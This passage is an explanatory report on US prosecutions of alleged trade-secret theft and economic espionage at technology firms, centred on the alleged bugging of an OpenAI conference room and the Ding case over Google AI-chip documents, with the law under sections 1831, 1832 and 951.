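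According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, a grand jury first indicted Ding on four counts of trade-secret theft. A later indictment added economic-espionage counts, which carry up to 15 years in prison rather than the ten for trade-secret theft. The charges can also leave out a state link altogether. In *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, the Department announced theft and obstruction charges against three engineers and alleged that confidential data went to Iran, among other places. In the Twitter case, by contrast, the initial charges in the Department's *Criminal Complaint* included acting as a foreign government's agent.

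A lesser charge on its own counts slightly against state direction, although news readers sometimes take it as a sign that a spy case is coming. Prosecutors often begin with a lesser charge when a state was involved, but it is the only kind they should ever bring when no state was involved.

### The recorder and the arrest

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California, Berkeley, joined OpenAI in July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty, and the claims below about his conduct are allegations unless he or his lawyers have confirmed them.

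OpenAI found the recorder on 30 September 2026 during a routine check, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which drew on the Financial Times. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Investigators identified it as a Seeed Studio XIAO ESP32-S3, a thumb-sized, Chinese-made board with a microphone and memory-card storage, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). Hobbyists use such boards in home electronics projects.

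RMF24's *Podsłuch w sercu OpenAI* reported that OpenAI called the FBI and used its own AI models to help work out who had installed the device. According to *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an article on the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, the company also set a trap by putting a camera in the room, which recorded Alfozan coming in on 5 October and looking behind the television. Security staff searched a bag he left in another room that day and found a second, similar recorder along with his wallet and identity card. Some later reports say the first device was installed on 5 October, but OpenAI had already found it by then, and prosecutors date its installation to about 28 September.

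The complaint also relied on questions typed into AI tools. Between 17 August and 16 September, investigators say, Alfozan asked an internal productivity tool where outside partners usually met OpenAI staff and which meetings were scheduled in a particular room that day. Channel 24's *В офісі OpenAI знайшли пристрій для підслуховування розмов керівництва* reports that in September someone used his wife's chatbot account to ask how to build a recorder that would run continuously, how to access it remotely and how to encrypt its recordings. Investigators would also have to prove who typed the questions on his wife's account, because more than one person in a household can use an account.

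The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. Prosecutors charged him with one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. To convict him, a jury would have to find that he acted intentionally and that the people in the room could reasonably expect not to be recorded. It would not have to determine why he did it or whom the recordings were for, and the complaint specified neither.

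Alfozan's first lawyer, William Pernik, said the allegations did not fit his client's character. Pernik wanted to test the evidence to learn what had happened, who was responsible and why.

### October: the Saudi contacts and the refusal of bail

Most of what the public knows about Saudi Arabia's part in the case comes from arguments over bail. In a bail dispute, prosecutors have to show that a defendant may flee or endanger others, and they can rely on material that a judge might not let a jury hear. Ties to a foreign government are clearly relevant to whether a defendant might flee, but they may be much weaker evidence of why someone hid a recorder.

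On Sunday 18 October, prosecutors filed a memo asking the court to keep Alfozan in custody. They said that he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture in the kingdom, as Ortutay and Marcelo reported in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). Alfozan had answered that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested, when he would fully own the shares that formed part of his pay.

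Prosecutors also said he was days from leaving the country. He had booked one-way flights to Saudi Arabia for himself, his wife and their baby son for 12 October. After his arrest, his wife and son left on 10 October on one-way tickets that a Saudi military official had booked and paid for.

Alfozan's lawyers responded to the evidence about his flights by saying that he bought the original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, and that the family planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia and return. They said he often bought one-way tickets because his work schedule changed, and counted 96 of them among 138 airline bookings in his email since January 2021 (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI bugging case comes to court*). He also had an interview for US citizenship scheduled for November. Someone planning to flee might still keep such an appointment, but a pending application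 and about 15 years in the country are real reasons to stay.

On 19 October the magistrate judge, Alex Tse, refused bail. The Saudi government had offered to guarantee a $1 million bond, but Tse doubted that the bond would bring Alfozan back if the government could repay him. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported that Tse found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear in court. There was a precedent in 2017, when a Saudi student awaiting trial in Portland, Oregon, over a fatal car crash removed his ankle monitor and fled home after the Saudi consulate had provided money for his bail. That case shows that Saudi officials help citizens who face ordinary criminal charges, so their help to Alfozan's family is weak evidence that he worked for them.

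### November: "not aware of any" evidence

News reports in the autumn said that prosecutors were considering espionage charges. On 17 November, Alfozan still faced only the interception count, and his lawyers asked for a speedy trial. District Judge Vince Chhabria set the trial for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). The judge was worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should, and prosecutors had until 24 November to hand over FBI reports. Prosecutors objected to the defence's plan to review the evidence with Claude, an AI model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

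That week prosecutors conceded to the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that Alfozan had spied, taken trade secrets or worked for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. His new lawyer, David Rizk, relied on this concession when he asked for bail again on Friday 20 November. Prosecutors replied that Rizk seemed to assume "without support" that their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

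On Monday 23 November, prosecutors filed a much fuller account. They said agents had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal laptop, with more than 160 hours of recordings from dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. At least one was a meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government. They also alleged that Alfozan had photographed a confidential document containing the terms of a deal between OpenAI and another company.

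A device installed on about 28 September and found by staff on the 30th could have recorded at most 72 hours of audio. There is more audio than that, so the rest must come from an earlier installation or a different recorder. If those recordings began early in September, Alfozan may have bought the family's tickets after the recording started, which would weaken his lawyers' point about the order of events.

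Prosecutors said that Alfozan had been in touch with Saudi Arabia's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, including the minister, in August and September. He had also asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with the ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. When ministry officials visited OpenAI on 9 September, he looked for details of the visit and any internal discussion of it. The minister was in San Francisco that month and attended a round table that Alfozan hosted, according to Antena 3.

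Tse ordered Alfozan's release the next day, over the prosecutors' objection. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to the Hindustan Times, which cited The New York Times. At the same hearing, the prosecutor Nick Parker told Tse that one of Alfozan's devices held 540 recordings, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and that Alfozan's computer contained trade-secret material. Rizk expected that most or all of the government's concerns would "prove illusory".

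The prosecutors' two positions may be consistent. Having an employer's secrets on a personal computer is suspicious, but a theft charge also requires proof of intent, and contact with a ministry doesn't prove that someone works for it. Agents may also have learned more between the two statements. Either way, when prosecutors said they were "not aware of any", they were describing the evidence they had in the third week of November.

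To be released, Alfozan had to put up $500,000 of the $1 million bond, and three old friends guaranteed the rest. This partly met the objection to a Saudi guarantee, because his own money and his friends' were at stake. He also had to wear a GPS ankle monitor, obey a curfew and stay in the Northern District of California.

On 25 November prosecutors asked the court to put Alfozan back in custody, and a judge was due to hear the motion on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. They argued that his reasons to leave were as strong as when Tse first detained him. They also cited a WhatsApp exchange from May 2026 in which the member of the royal family told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did. Alfozan replied "100", slang for full agreement, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of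 Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). His lawyer said Alfozan was complying with every condition of his release and would not flee. The trial date remained 20 January, though the defence planned to ask for more time.

### What officials said and what they charged

Kash Patel, the FBI director, called the case a counterintelligence matter and said the device was meant to capture discussions of OpenAI's superintelligence technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the case had national security implications. The only charge was for intercepting conversations.

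Patel and Clayton could both be right even if no state was involved. A hidden recorder in a room where executives meet government officials is a proper subject for a counterintelligence inquiry, and leaked conversations could harm national security whoever recorded them. But people who hear "counterintelligence" from the head of the FBI will probably conclude that agents have found a foreign intelligence service behind the recording, although prosecutors told a judge six weeks later that they had no evidence of that.

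Descriptions of the device also varied. OpenAI called it sophisticated, with advanced encryption and a design meant to evade detection. It was rudimentary, according to the Financial Times account relayed by Antena 3. Both descriptions may be fair, since a capable engineer can add good encryption to a cheap hobby board. Neither helps much in identifying a state, because an intelligence service can supply better equipment but might prefer a part that anyone can buy.

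OpenAI said in October that it had found no sign that Alfozan improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. That was before prosecutors described the audio on his laptop, and the recordings could still contain valuable plans.

### Two readings of the same evidence

Alfozan's lawyers say the government has produced no evidence that he acted for Saudi intelligence, and have described him as an "overly curious tinkerer" with no worse motive. They have responded in detail to the evidence about flights. For most of the other items, the right-hand column below gives the innocent explanation that best fits their description of him, though they may offer a different one at trial.

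| Evidence | If a state directed him | If no state did |
|---|---|---|
| Two recorders and questions about how to build one | Someone wanted a permanent ear in the room where OpenAI met governments | A hobbyist used a hobby part, and left the second recorder in a bag with his own identity card |
| More than 160 hours of audio, with AI-made transcripts that prosecutors say he sorted by date and content | He was preparing material for someone else to read | He wanted to know what his bosses were planning, and nobody listens to 160 hours without transcripts |
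| The recorded meeting with a foreign government and the photographed deal terms | He chose subjects that a government would value | A recorder in that room would pick up such meetings anyway, and the deal interested him as an employee |
| Contacts with the Saudi ministry and searches about its visit | The ministry wanted to know OpenAI's side of the talks | He was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and hosted the minister at a public event, so the visit naturally interested him |
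| Messages with a member of the royal family | The approach was a form of recruitment, and staying at OpenAI kept him useful | It was a job offer, and he stayed for his stock |
| Flights and the bond offer | A government was protecting someone who worked for it | A government was helping a citizen's family, and he often bought one-way tickets |

The flights and the job offer are weak evidence, because both would be unsurprising for a successful Saudi engineer with no connection to espionage. The searches about the ministry's visit are stronger evidence, because prosecutors place them in the same weeks as the recordings and the contacts with the ministry, and someone who was only curious about OpenAI would have had less reason to focus on Saudi Arabia. But he was a Saudi citizen considering jobs there, and Humain's dealings with OpenAI could have affected his prospects.

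That suggests a possibility between the two columns. Someone hoping for a senior post in Riyadh might collect information without being asked, to impress a future employer, and this could benefit a state that had not directed it. No public evidence establishes that Alfozan did this, but the messages about recruitment are about as consistent with it as with acting on a state's instructions.

Prosecutors have not publicly described an instruction, a payment for information or a recording that reached anyone in Saudi Arabia. This is some evidence that they had not found any when they opposed his release, because they could read at least some of his WhatsApp messages and had every reason to show the judge the most damaging ones. The exchange they quoted was about where he should work. But they may still be searching his devices, and he may have used other accounts or deleted messages. He also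 met the minister in person, and a request made then would have left no message.

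## What must prosecutors prove to tie a theft to a state?

Prosecutors can win an economic espionage conviction without showing that a foreign official instructed or paid the thief, because the crime depends on what the thief intended or knew about who would benefit. Proving that state of mind can still be difficult. In the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, a jury found that prosecutors had proved it, but the judge then ruled that no reasonable jury could have reached that finding.

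### Sections 1831 and 1832

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes, economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) and the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain (§ 1832). Both cover taking, copying, uploading, or sending a trade secret, possessing one while knowing it was stolen, and attempting or conspiring to do any of these. For either crime, prosecutors must show that the owner took reasonable measures to protect the information and that it had economic value because others did not know it.

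The charges differ in the thief's state of mind and the punishment. The charges in the table below come from the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against Ding, and the maximum penalties come from its *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*.

| | Theft of trade secrets (1832) | Economic espionage (1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to benefit | Anyone except the owner, including the thief | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent |
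| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any kind |
| State of mind about the benefit | Intent | Intent or knowledge |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend it or know it will happen | Not required |
| Link to trade | The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Not required |
| Maximum for an individual, per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

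If an engineer gives a sonar design to a foreign navy for free, out of patriotism, Section 1831 fits the case well, but Section 1832 fits badly because the navy may gain no money from the design. Section 1831 also covers an engineer who cares only about the fee but knows that the buyer is a foreign government ministry.

Section 1831 applies to more than ministries. A foreign agent is an officer, employee or representative of a foreign government. Under the Second Circuit's 2024 appeal ruling in *United States of America v. Xiaoqing Zheng*, a foreign instrumentality is any body "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated by a foreign government". A public university or a state-owned investor can easily meet that definition. At Zheng's trial, a political scientist testified that the Chinese government basically owns the country's universities and that the line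 between public and private bodies is very blurred. Prosecutors can therefore choose from many possible beneficiaries in China, but they must still show that the defendant had one of them in mind.

### Zheng and the sunrise

Xiaoqing Zheng, a US citizen since 2004, designed turbine seals for General Electric (GE) in New York state. From about 2016 he also ran two companies in China that developed seals. He had told GE about a small family business there, and GE had warned him to be extremely careful not to use its proprietary information. In July 2018, monitoring software recorded him encrypting 40 GE files, hiding them inside a picture of a sunrise and e-mailing the picture to himself under the subject line "nice view".

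Zheng's lawyers asked the trial judge to tell jurors that they could convict him of economic espionage only if they found some involvement by a foreign government, such as intelligence activity that it sponsored or coordinated. She refused, and the Second Circuit agreed with her. It reasoned that section 1831 covers only the actions of "whoever" takes the secret and mentions a foreign government only as the intended beneficiary. The word "espionage" in the section's title cannot add a requirement when the text is clear. The court relied on a 2011 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, that liability can rest on the defendant's intent alone.

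Zheng said that he had intended at most to benefit himself, through businesses that happened to match Chinese policy. The trial judge answered that someone can intend to benefit both himself and a government. The evidence that Zheng intended both included a 2017 application to a provincial committee, in which one of his companies promised to fill a gap in China's technology and cited the national five-year plan. The project would have needed about 620 million yuan. In 2016 his nephew and business partner had messaged him that a provincial body had approved an investment of 50 million.

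Even so, the jury split, convicting Zheng of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, acquitting him on four other counts and failing to agree on seven. Conspiracy was easier to prove in one respect, because prosecutors did not have to show that the files contained trade secrets, only that Zheng had agreed to take information he reasonably believed to be secret. The judge sentenced him to 24 months, although the advisory range was 63 to 78.

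### Ding's uploads and his start-ups

Ding joined Google in 2019, worked on the software that makes thousands of AI chips run as one machine, and became a permanent resident in 2021. According to The Wire China, which followed the trial evidence, a recruiter introduced him to six companies in China in 2021 and early 2022, with little success. One rejected him for having too little experience with graphics chips. In May 2022 he had a call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up backed by the payments company Ant Group. On 21 May he uploaded 129 files to a personal account.

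Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer in June, at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800). In August its chairman asked him about an internal Google document library and whether confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that they applied to the documents, but not to knowledge once a person had left the job. That is roughly true of general skill, but the law can protect trade secrets even in a former employee's memory.

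Ding spent the winter in China and helped Rongshu look for investors. Several venture capital firms declined to invest, one because it wanted more detail on how the technology would work. Prosecutors told the jury that Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for more, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The thefts in the indictment end on 17 April 2023, and the last upload of confidential material was on 2 May.

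Ding left Rongshu in late April. At the end of May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator, on behalf of his company, Zhisuan, which he incorporated that October. Prosecutors said that the demonstration video he submitted showed Google's technology, and that he made up an e-mail account for a Google vice-president so that he could give himself a reference.

Government bodies appear in the evidence only that autumn:

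- In early November, Ding told the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan.
- He also met officials of a government-sponsored technology zone in Chongqing, and Zhisuan signed a cooperation agreement with an institute at a university in Sichuan.
- On 17 November he circulated slides that cited national policies on AI.
- In December he applied to a talent programme in Shanghai. His application spoke of helping China to build computing infrastructure of international standard.
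- A company memo of 14 December listed government agencies and universities among Zhisuan's intended customers.

Google's security team noticed that month that Ding had uploaded 66 files to a second personal account. He was in China, where it was 1 a.m., when an investigator called him on 8 December. He said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted all Google's confidential material, and the investigator closed the case. Later in December, Ding downloaded the earlier files from his first account to his own computer. He resigned less than two weeks later, on the 26th.

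An outsider then told Google about a pitch that Ding had made in Beijing in November. The FBI searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. During the search he told agents that he had taken notes "only for my career". The judge later excluded the interview because the agents had not read Ding his rights. The remark would have helped to show that he wanted an economic benefit for himself, but it would also have counted against an intention to help a state.

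### How much did he take?

Reports of the case give very different totals, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files in the first indictment, from March 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | Confidential files in the February 2025 indictment |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything prosecutors said at trial that he had transferred between spring 2022 and spring 2023 |
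| 105 documents, 2,425 pages | The part that prosecutors called trade secrets |
| 66 files | A separate upload in December 2023, which led to the call from Google's investigator |

The "more than two thousand pages" in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* are the trade-secret pages, about a sixth of what the engineer transferred. The 105 documents fall into seven categories, mainly covering the design of Google's own AI chips, its graphics-chip systems, and the software and networking that connect them. Prosecutors charged each category once as theft and once as espionage, for a total of 14 counts.

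The defence argued that none of the 105 documents was a trade secret. More than 160,000 Google employees could open many of them, some had no confidentiality notice, and Google had published some of the information in patents. A defence expert found it "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. Prosecutors answered that the documents would let a rival skip much of the design work, on which Google had spent more than ten years. Ding's lawyer said Ding "never used" the documents and never transferred them or tried to sell them. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded them to anyone.

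On 29 January 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted the former Google engineer on all 14 counts. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026), but that conviction lasted less than seven months.

### The problem of dates

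The judge, Vince Chhabria, who is also handling the Alfozan case, had doubted the espionage counts long before the trial, but in June 2025 he refused to dismiss them. He took the same view of the law as the Second Circuit. A foreign government does not have to sponsor or coordinate the theft, as MLex's *Ex-Google engineer must face US indictment for AI trade secret theft* (2025) reported, and the thief does not have to disclose the secrets to anyone. The benefit can be reputational, strategic or tactical.

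But the judge thought some of the prosecutors' theories were much weaker than others, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*. It seemed "dubious" to him that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state by advancing its AI policies, when Ding could simply have been taking an opportunity the state offered. The company memo about selling to public universities and municipal governments was enough to get the counts to trial, though it was dated eight months after the last theft in the indictment.

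A defendant must have the guilty state of mind when committing the act, and every espionage count against Ding covered June 2022 to 17 April 2023. His known business contacts in that period were a privately backed start-up and several venture capital firms. The indictment listed three pieces of evidence under the heading of intent to benefit the Chinese government, and all three came from November and December 2023. At a hearing in June 2026, Judge Chhabria found it hard to infer Ding's intent in April from his conduct that autumn, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

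The prosecutors gave two answers. The first was that a jury could infer Ding's earlier intent from his later conduct. They argued that he had planned from as early as May 2022 to make a company succeed by partnering with Chinese state bodies, and that he carried out the plan in autumn 2023. Later actions do sometimes reveal an earlier plan, but nothing reported from 2022 mentions a state partner, and an engineer looking for any job in China would have left the same record that year.

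The prosecutors' second answer relied on Ding's download to his own computer in December 2023, when he was already dealing with state bodies. They called it a different means of committing the same crime, with the same secrets and goal. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete by April and that prosecutors had never told the jury the download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer said they could have fixed this at trial "with a few sentences".

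The indictment made this problem worse. Section 1831 also punishes possession of a stolen trade secret, and Ding still had the files in December 2023, but prosecutors charged him with possession only up to 17 April. A count dated December 2023 would have matched the act to their best evidence of intent, though it might still have failed for reasons other than the dates.

On 20 August 2026, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, even though the legal test required him to read the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution. He called the case "the rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence on one element (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*).

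### Making money from a government

Chhabria's second reason is easier to dispute. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as finding no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in the government. He wrote that by late 2023 the evidence "merely suggested" that Ding wanted to "make money off the Chinese government".

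Someone can want a government's money without intending to benefit that government, as when a contractor takes a grant and delivers nothing. Applicants to a talent programme will naturally write that their work would help the country, much as job applicants praise the employer, so the defence could argue that Ding wrote what the form required.

Most sellers, however, know that their customers benefit from what they buy. If Ding had used Google's designs to build a supercomputer for a state-owned company, he would have known that the company benefited, and under section 1831 knowledge is enough. Chhabria himself had accepted in 2025 that intending to provide services to government bodies could satisfy the section. The trial judge in Zheng's case held that wanting personal profit was no defence. The distinction between profit and benefit therefore seems too weak to have decided Ding's case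 alone, though the gap in time probably could have.

Zheng's case had no such gap, because the dealings with Chinese officials came before and during the theft. His company was already asking officials for support in 2016, and he sent GE files to his nephew in August and September 2017. Both cases include appeals to national policy, a talent programme and a start-up that hoped for state money.

Ding's clumsiness also counted in his favour. Atkins reported that Chhabria described the evidence of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, commented that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. Disorganised behaviour makes a long-held plan less likely, but inept people can still intend to help a state. Atkins also summarised the ruling as a failure to prove that Ding "intentionally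 colluded" with the Chinese government, which is misleading because prosecutors never had to prove collusion.

### Jurors of Chinese descent

Ding's nationality also came up in the case. In April 2025, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, Chhabria said he could not "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged espionage if the case had involved another country. He did not find that prosecutors had discriminated, and he let the charges go ahead.

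After the verdict, Ding's lawyers said that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. Each side may reject a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason, but the Constitution forbids rejecting them because of their race, and the defendant gets a new trial if a judge finds that prosecutors did so. Chhabria denied the claim in June 2026, according to Law360. MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) that on 29 June he also refused to acquit Ding of theft or order a new trial, and postponed his decision on the espionage counts.

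### A year less a day

Prosecutors asked for 70 months in prison. Ding replied that their proposal rested on speculative evidence (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). His lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, saying that he was the main carer for his eight-year-old son, that Zhisuan was defunct and that he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company.

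On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release. The judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" and said the standard range of zero to six months did not reflect its seriousness, Mint reported. Ding must also pay just over $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports a fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500.

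The missing day may matter to Ding, who could face deportation. Under immigration law, a theft conviction with a prison term of at least a year is an "aggravated felony", which leaves a green-card holder very few defences against deportation. Other parts of the definition, such as the one covering frauds with large losses, could still apply to him.

A finding that a state stood to benefit does not reliably bring a longer sentence. Zheng received 24 months for conspiracy to commit economic espionage. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in southern California, pleaded guilty to one count of ordinary trade-secret theft and received 46 months, according to the Department of Justice. He had transferred more than 3,600 files, and the stolen technology included systems for detecting missile launches. In both cases, as in Ding's, the judge had to weigh the material's value and the harm its loss could do.

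Both sides have appealed in Ding's case. The government wants the espionage verdicts restored, according to the Associated Press, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is contesting the theft convictions. The government can appeal because Chhabria ruled after the jury had reached its verdict. If the government wins, the appeals court can restore the verdict without a second trial. If Ding persuaded the court that none of the 105 documents was a trade secret, the espionage counts would fail too, because both crimes require a trade secret.

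### Cases against companies, and a professor

Prosecutors have also charged the alleged beneficiaries. In theory, charging a state-owned company makes the link to a state easier to prove, because one that steals for itself plainly intends to benefit a foreign instrumentality. But prosecutors then have to prove what a foreign organisation did, often without access to the records and witnesses they need.

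The longest of these cases concerned DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. Prosecutors alleged that Chinese officials had enlisted Walter Liew, an engineer in California, to obtain the process. They said he then sold it to the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and three subsidiaries under contracts worth about $28 million. A jury convicted Liew in 2014, and the judge sentenced him to 15 years. Prosecutors had charged the companies in 2012, but the companies fought for years over whether the government had properly served them with a summons and whether they had immunity as part of a foreign state.

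The Pangang companies lost on immunity because the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act defines a foreign instrumentality more narrowly than the Economic Espionage Act does. Under the immunity statute, a company generally qualifies only if the state directly owns a majority of it, and the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2021 that the Pangang companies had not met that test. A company can therefore count as part of the state when prosecutors name it as the beneficiary of a theft, but not when it claims immunity.

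The Pangang trial began on 7 July 2026. Six days later, prosecutors dropped the case for good. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case—With Prejudice* (2026) reports that they gave no reason and suggests that decades-old events in two countries were very hard to prove. The dismissal is not a finding that the companies were innocent, and it does not affect Liew's conviction.

In 2018 prosecutors charged Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed chipmaker, with conspiring to steal memory-chip designs from Micron, an American company. Saunders's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* reports that President Trump told the United Nations that a company owned by the Chinese state had allegedly taken designs worth up to $8.7 billion. In February 2024 a judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in a trial without a jury because prosecutors had not proved that it misappropriated Micron's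 secrets. The case did not fail over the company's connection to the state. United Microelectronics, a Taiwanese chipmaker charged alongside it, had pleaded guilty to a trade-secret offence in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine.

In 2020 a federal judge in California, again without a jury, did convict Hao Zhang of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, and later sentenced him to 18 months. Zhang, a professor at Tianjin University, had earlier worked for Skyworks, an American maker of phone components. The secrets came from Skyworks and a second company, Avago, and concerned filters that help phones separate wireless signals. According to prosecutors, Zhang and a colleague were arranging with the university to manufacture the filters in China while they still worked for the American firms. Tianjin is a state university, so prosecutors could point to a foreign instrumentality that was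 involved at the time of the theft.

### Sanctions over the same theft

The State Department can act on less evidence than any of these prosecutions needed. On 19 October 2026, it sanctioned five Chinese entities over the Ding theft, two months after his acquittal on the espionage counts. The Associated Press identified them as Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. Some accounts, including *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026), still describe the sanctions as following Ding's earlier conviction.

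The department relied on the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a January 2023 law that it first used in February 2026. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) reported that the department sanctioned the Russian company Operation Zero, an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates and one individual that month. The law covers foreign parties that have knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets, if the theft poses a significant threat to US security or the economy. Officials can impose sanctions without convincing a jury or showing that a foreign government benefited. A sanctioned company can sue, but American courts usually defer to the government in such cases.

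The law applies only to thefts on or after 5 January 2023, and by The Wire China's count Ding had uploaded 55 of the 105 alleged trade secrets in the summer of 2022. At most 50 can fall within the period, unless the download in December 2023 counts as a new theft. Zhisuan did not legally exist until October 2023, months after the last of those uploads, so the case that it "benefited from" the thefts is stronger than the case that it committed them. Rongshu, which hired Ding while he was copying the files, is not among the five.

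In explaining the sanctions on MiraclePlus, the State Department cited the seed money the incubator gave Zhisuan for a 7% stake. At Ding's trial, however, prosecutors portrayed MiraclePlus as one of the parties he had deceived, with a false reference and a demonstration of technology that was not his. The sanctions probably matter more to MiraclePlus than to Zhisuan, because an incubator needs investors and banks, and Ding's lawyers had already described Zhisuan as defunct.

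China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's AI progress had nothing to do with "so-called" theft. It promised unspecified countermeasures. The sanctions do not reverse Chhabria's ruling, and they are not a finding that Ding worked for China or meant to help its government.

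## What evidence has proved state direction in court?

Economic espionage depends on whom the thief meant to benefit, so prosecutors can win without showing that any government asked for anything. Acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government is a different federal crime, and it requires proof that the person agreed to take directions. Prosecutors never charged Linwei Ding with that crime, but they did charge two former Twitter employees with it. The court rulings in the Twitter case describe in detail how people close to a government reached staff inside the company.

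### Section 951 and the Foreign Agents Registration Act

Federal law (18 U.S.C. § 951, reprinted in the Department of Justice's *FARA Related Statutes*) makes it a crime to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without first notifying the attorney general. An agent is someone who has agreed to work in the country under the "direction or control" of a foreign government or one of its officials. The maximum sentence is ten years.

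The section exempts diplomats, officials whom their government openly acknowledges, and anyone engaged in a legal commercial transaction. The last exemption covers an engineer who builds a website for an embassy, but not one who sells the embassy an employer's files, because that sale is illegal.

The hard part for prosecutors is proving the agent's relationship with the foreign government. They seldom have trouble showing that the agent failed to notify the attorney general, because spies don't give that notice, and they don't have to show that the information was secret.

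The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), the 1938 law on undeclared political and publicity work, is broader than section 951 in two ways. The client can be a foreign company or private individual as well as a government, according to the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Acting at a client's "request" can also be enough, whereas section 951 requires direction or control, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). But FARA covers only listed activities such as lobbying, fundraising and public relations, while section 951 covers any act. A wilful FARA violation carries up to five years in prison.

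If a foreign ministry asked an AI engineer to write articles against chip controls, FARA would probably apply, even though the ministry only made a request. If the ministry instead directed the engineer to report which customers visit the office, FARA would be largely irrelevant, but section 951 could apply.

The attorney general's February 2025 memo limited criminal charges under both FARA and section 951 to conduct like traditional espionage, according to the text quoted by FARA.us. King & Spalding's *Trump's DOJ Rolls Back Enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2025) suggests that this limit may prevent charges over foreign campaigns to influence American opinion, but not over operations that take information out of the country. An employee who copied an AI firm's files for a foreign intelligence service would still face charges under that policy.

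### A watch, a dossier and three payments

Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, joined Twitter in 2013 to promote the service to prominent people in the Middle East and North Africa. Half of Twitter's users in the region were in Saudi Arabia, so contact with powerful Saudis was part of his job and was poor evidence against him on its own. The trial judge's ruling and the Ninth Circuit's opinion, both in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026), describe the other evidence.

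In June 2014 Abouammo arranged an office tour for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs. One of the visitors was a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, who is now crown prince. The grand jury did not charge the adviser.

| Date | What the adviser did | What Abouammo did |
|---|---|---|
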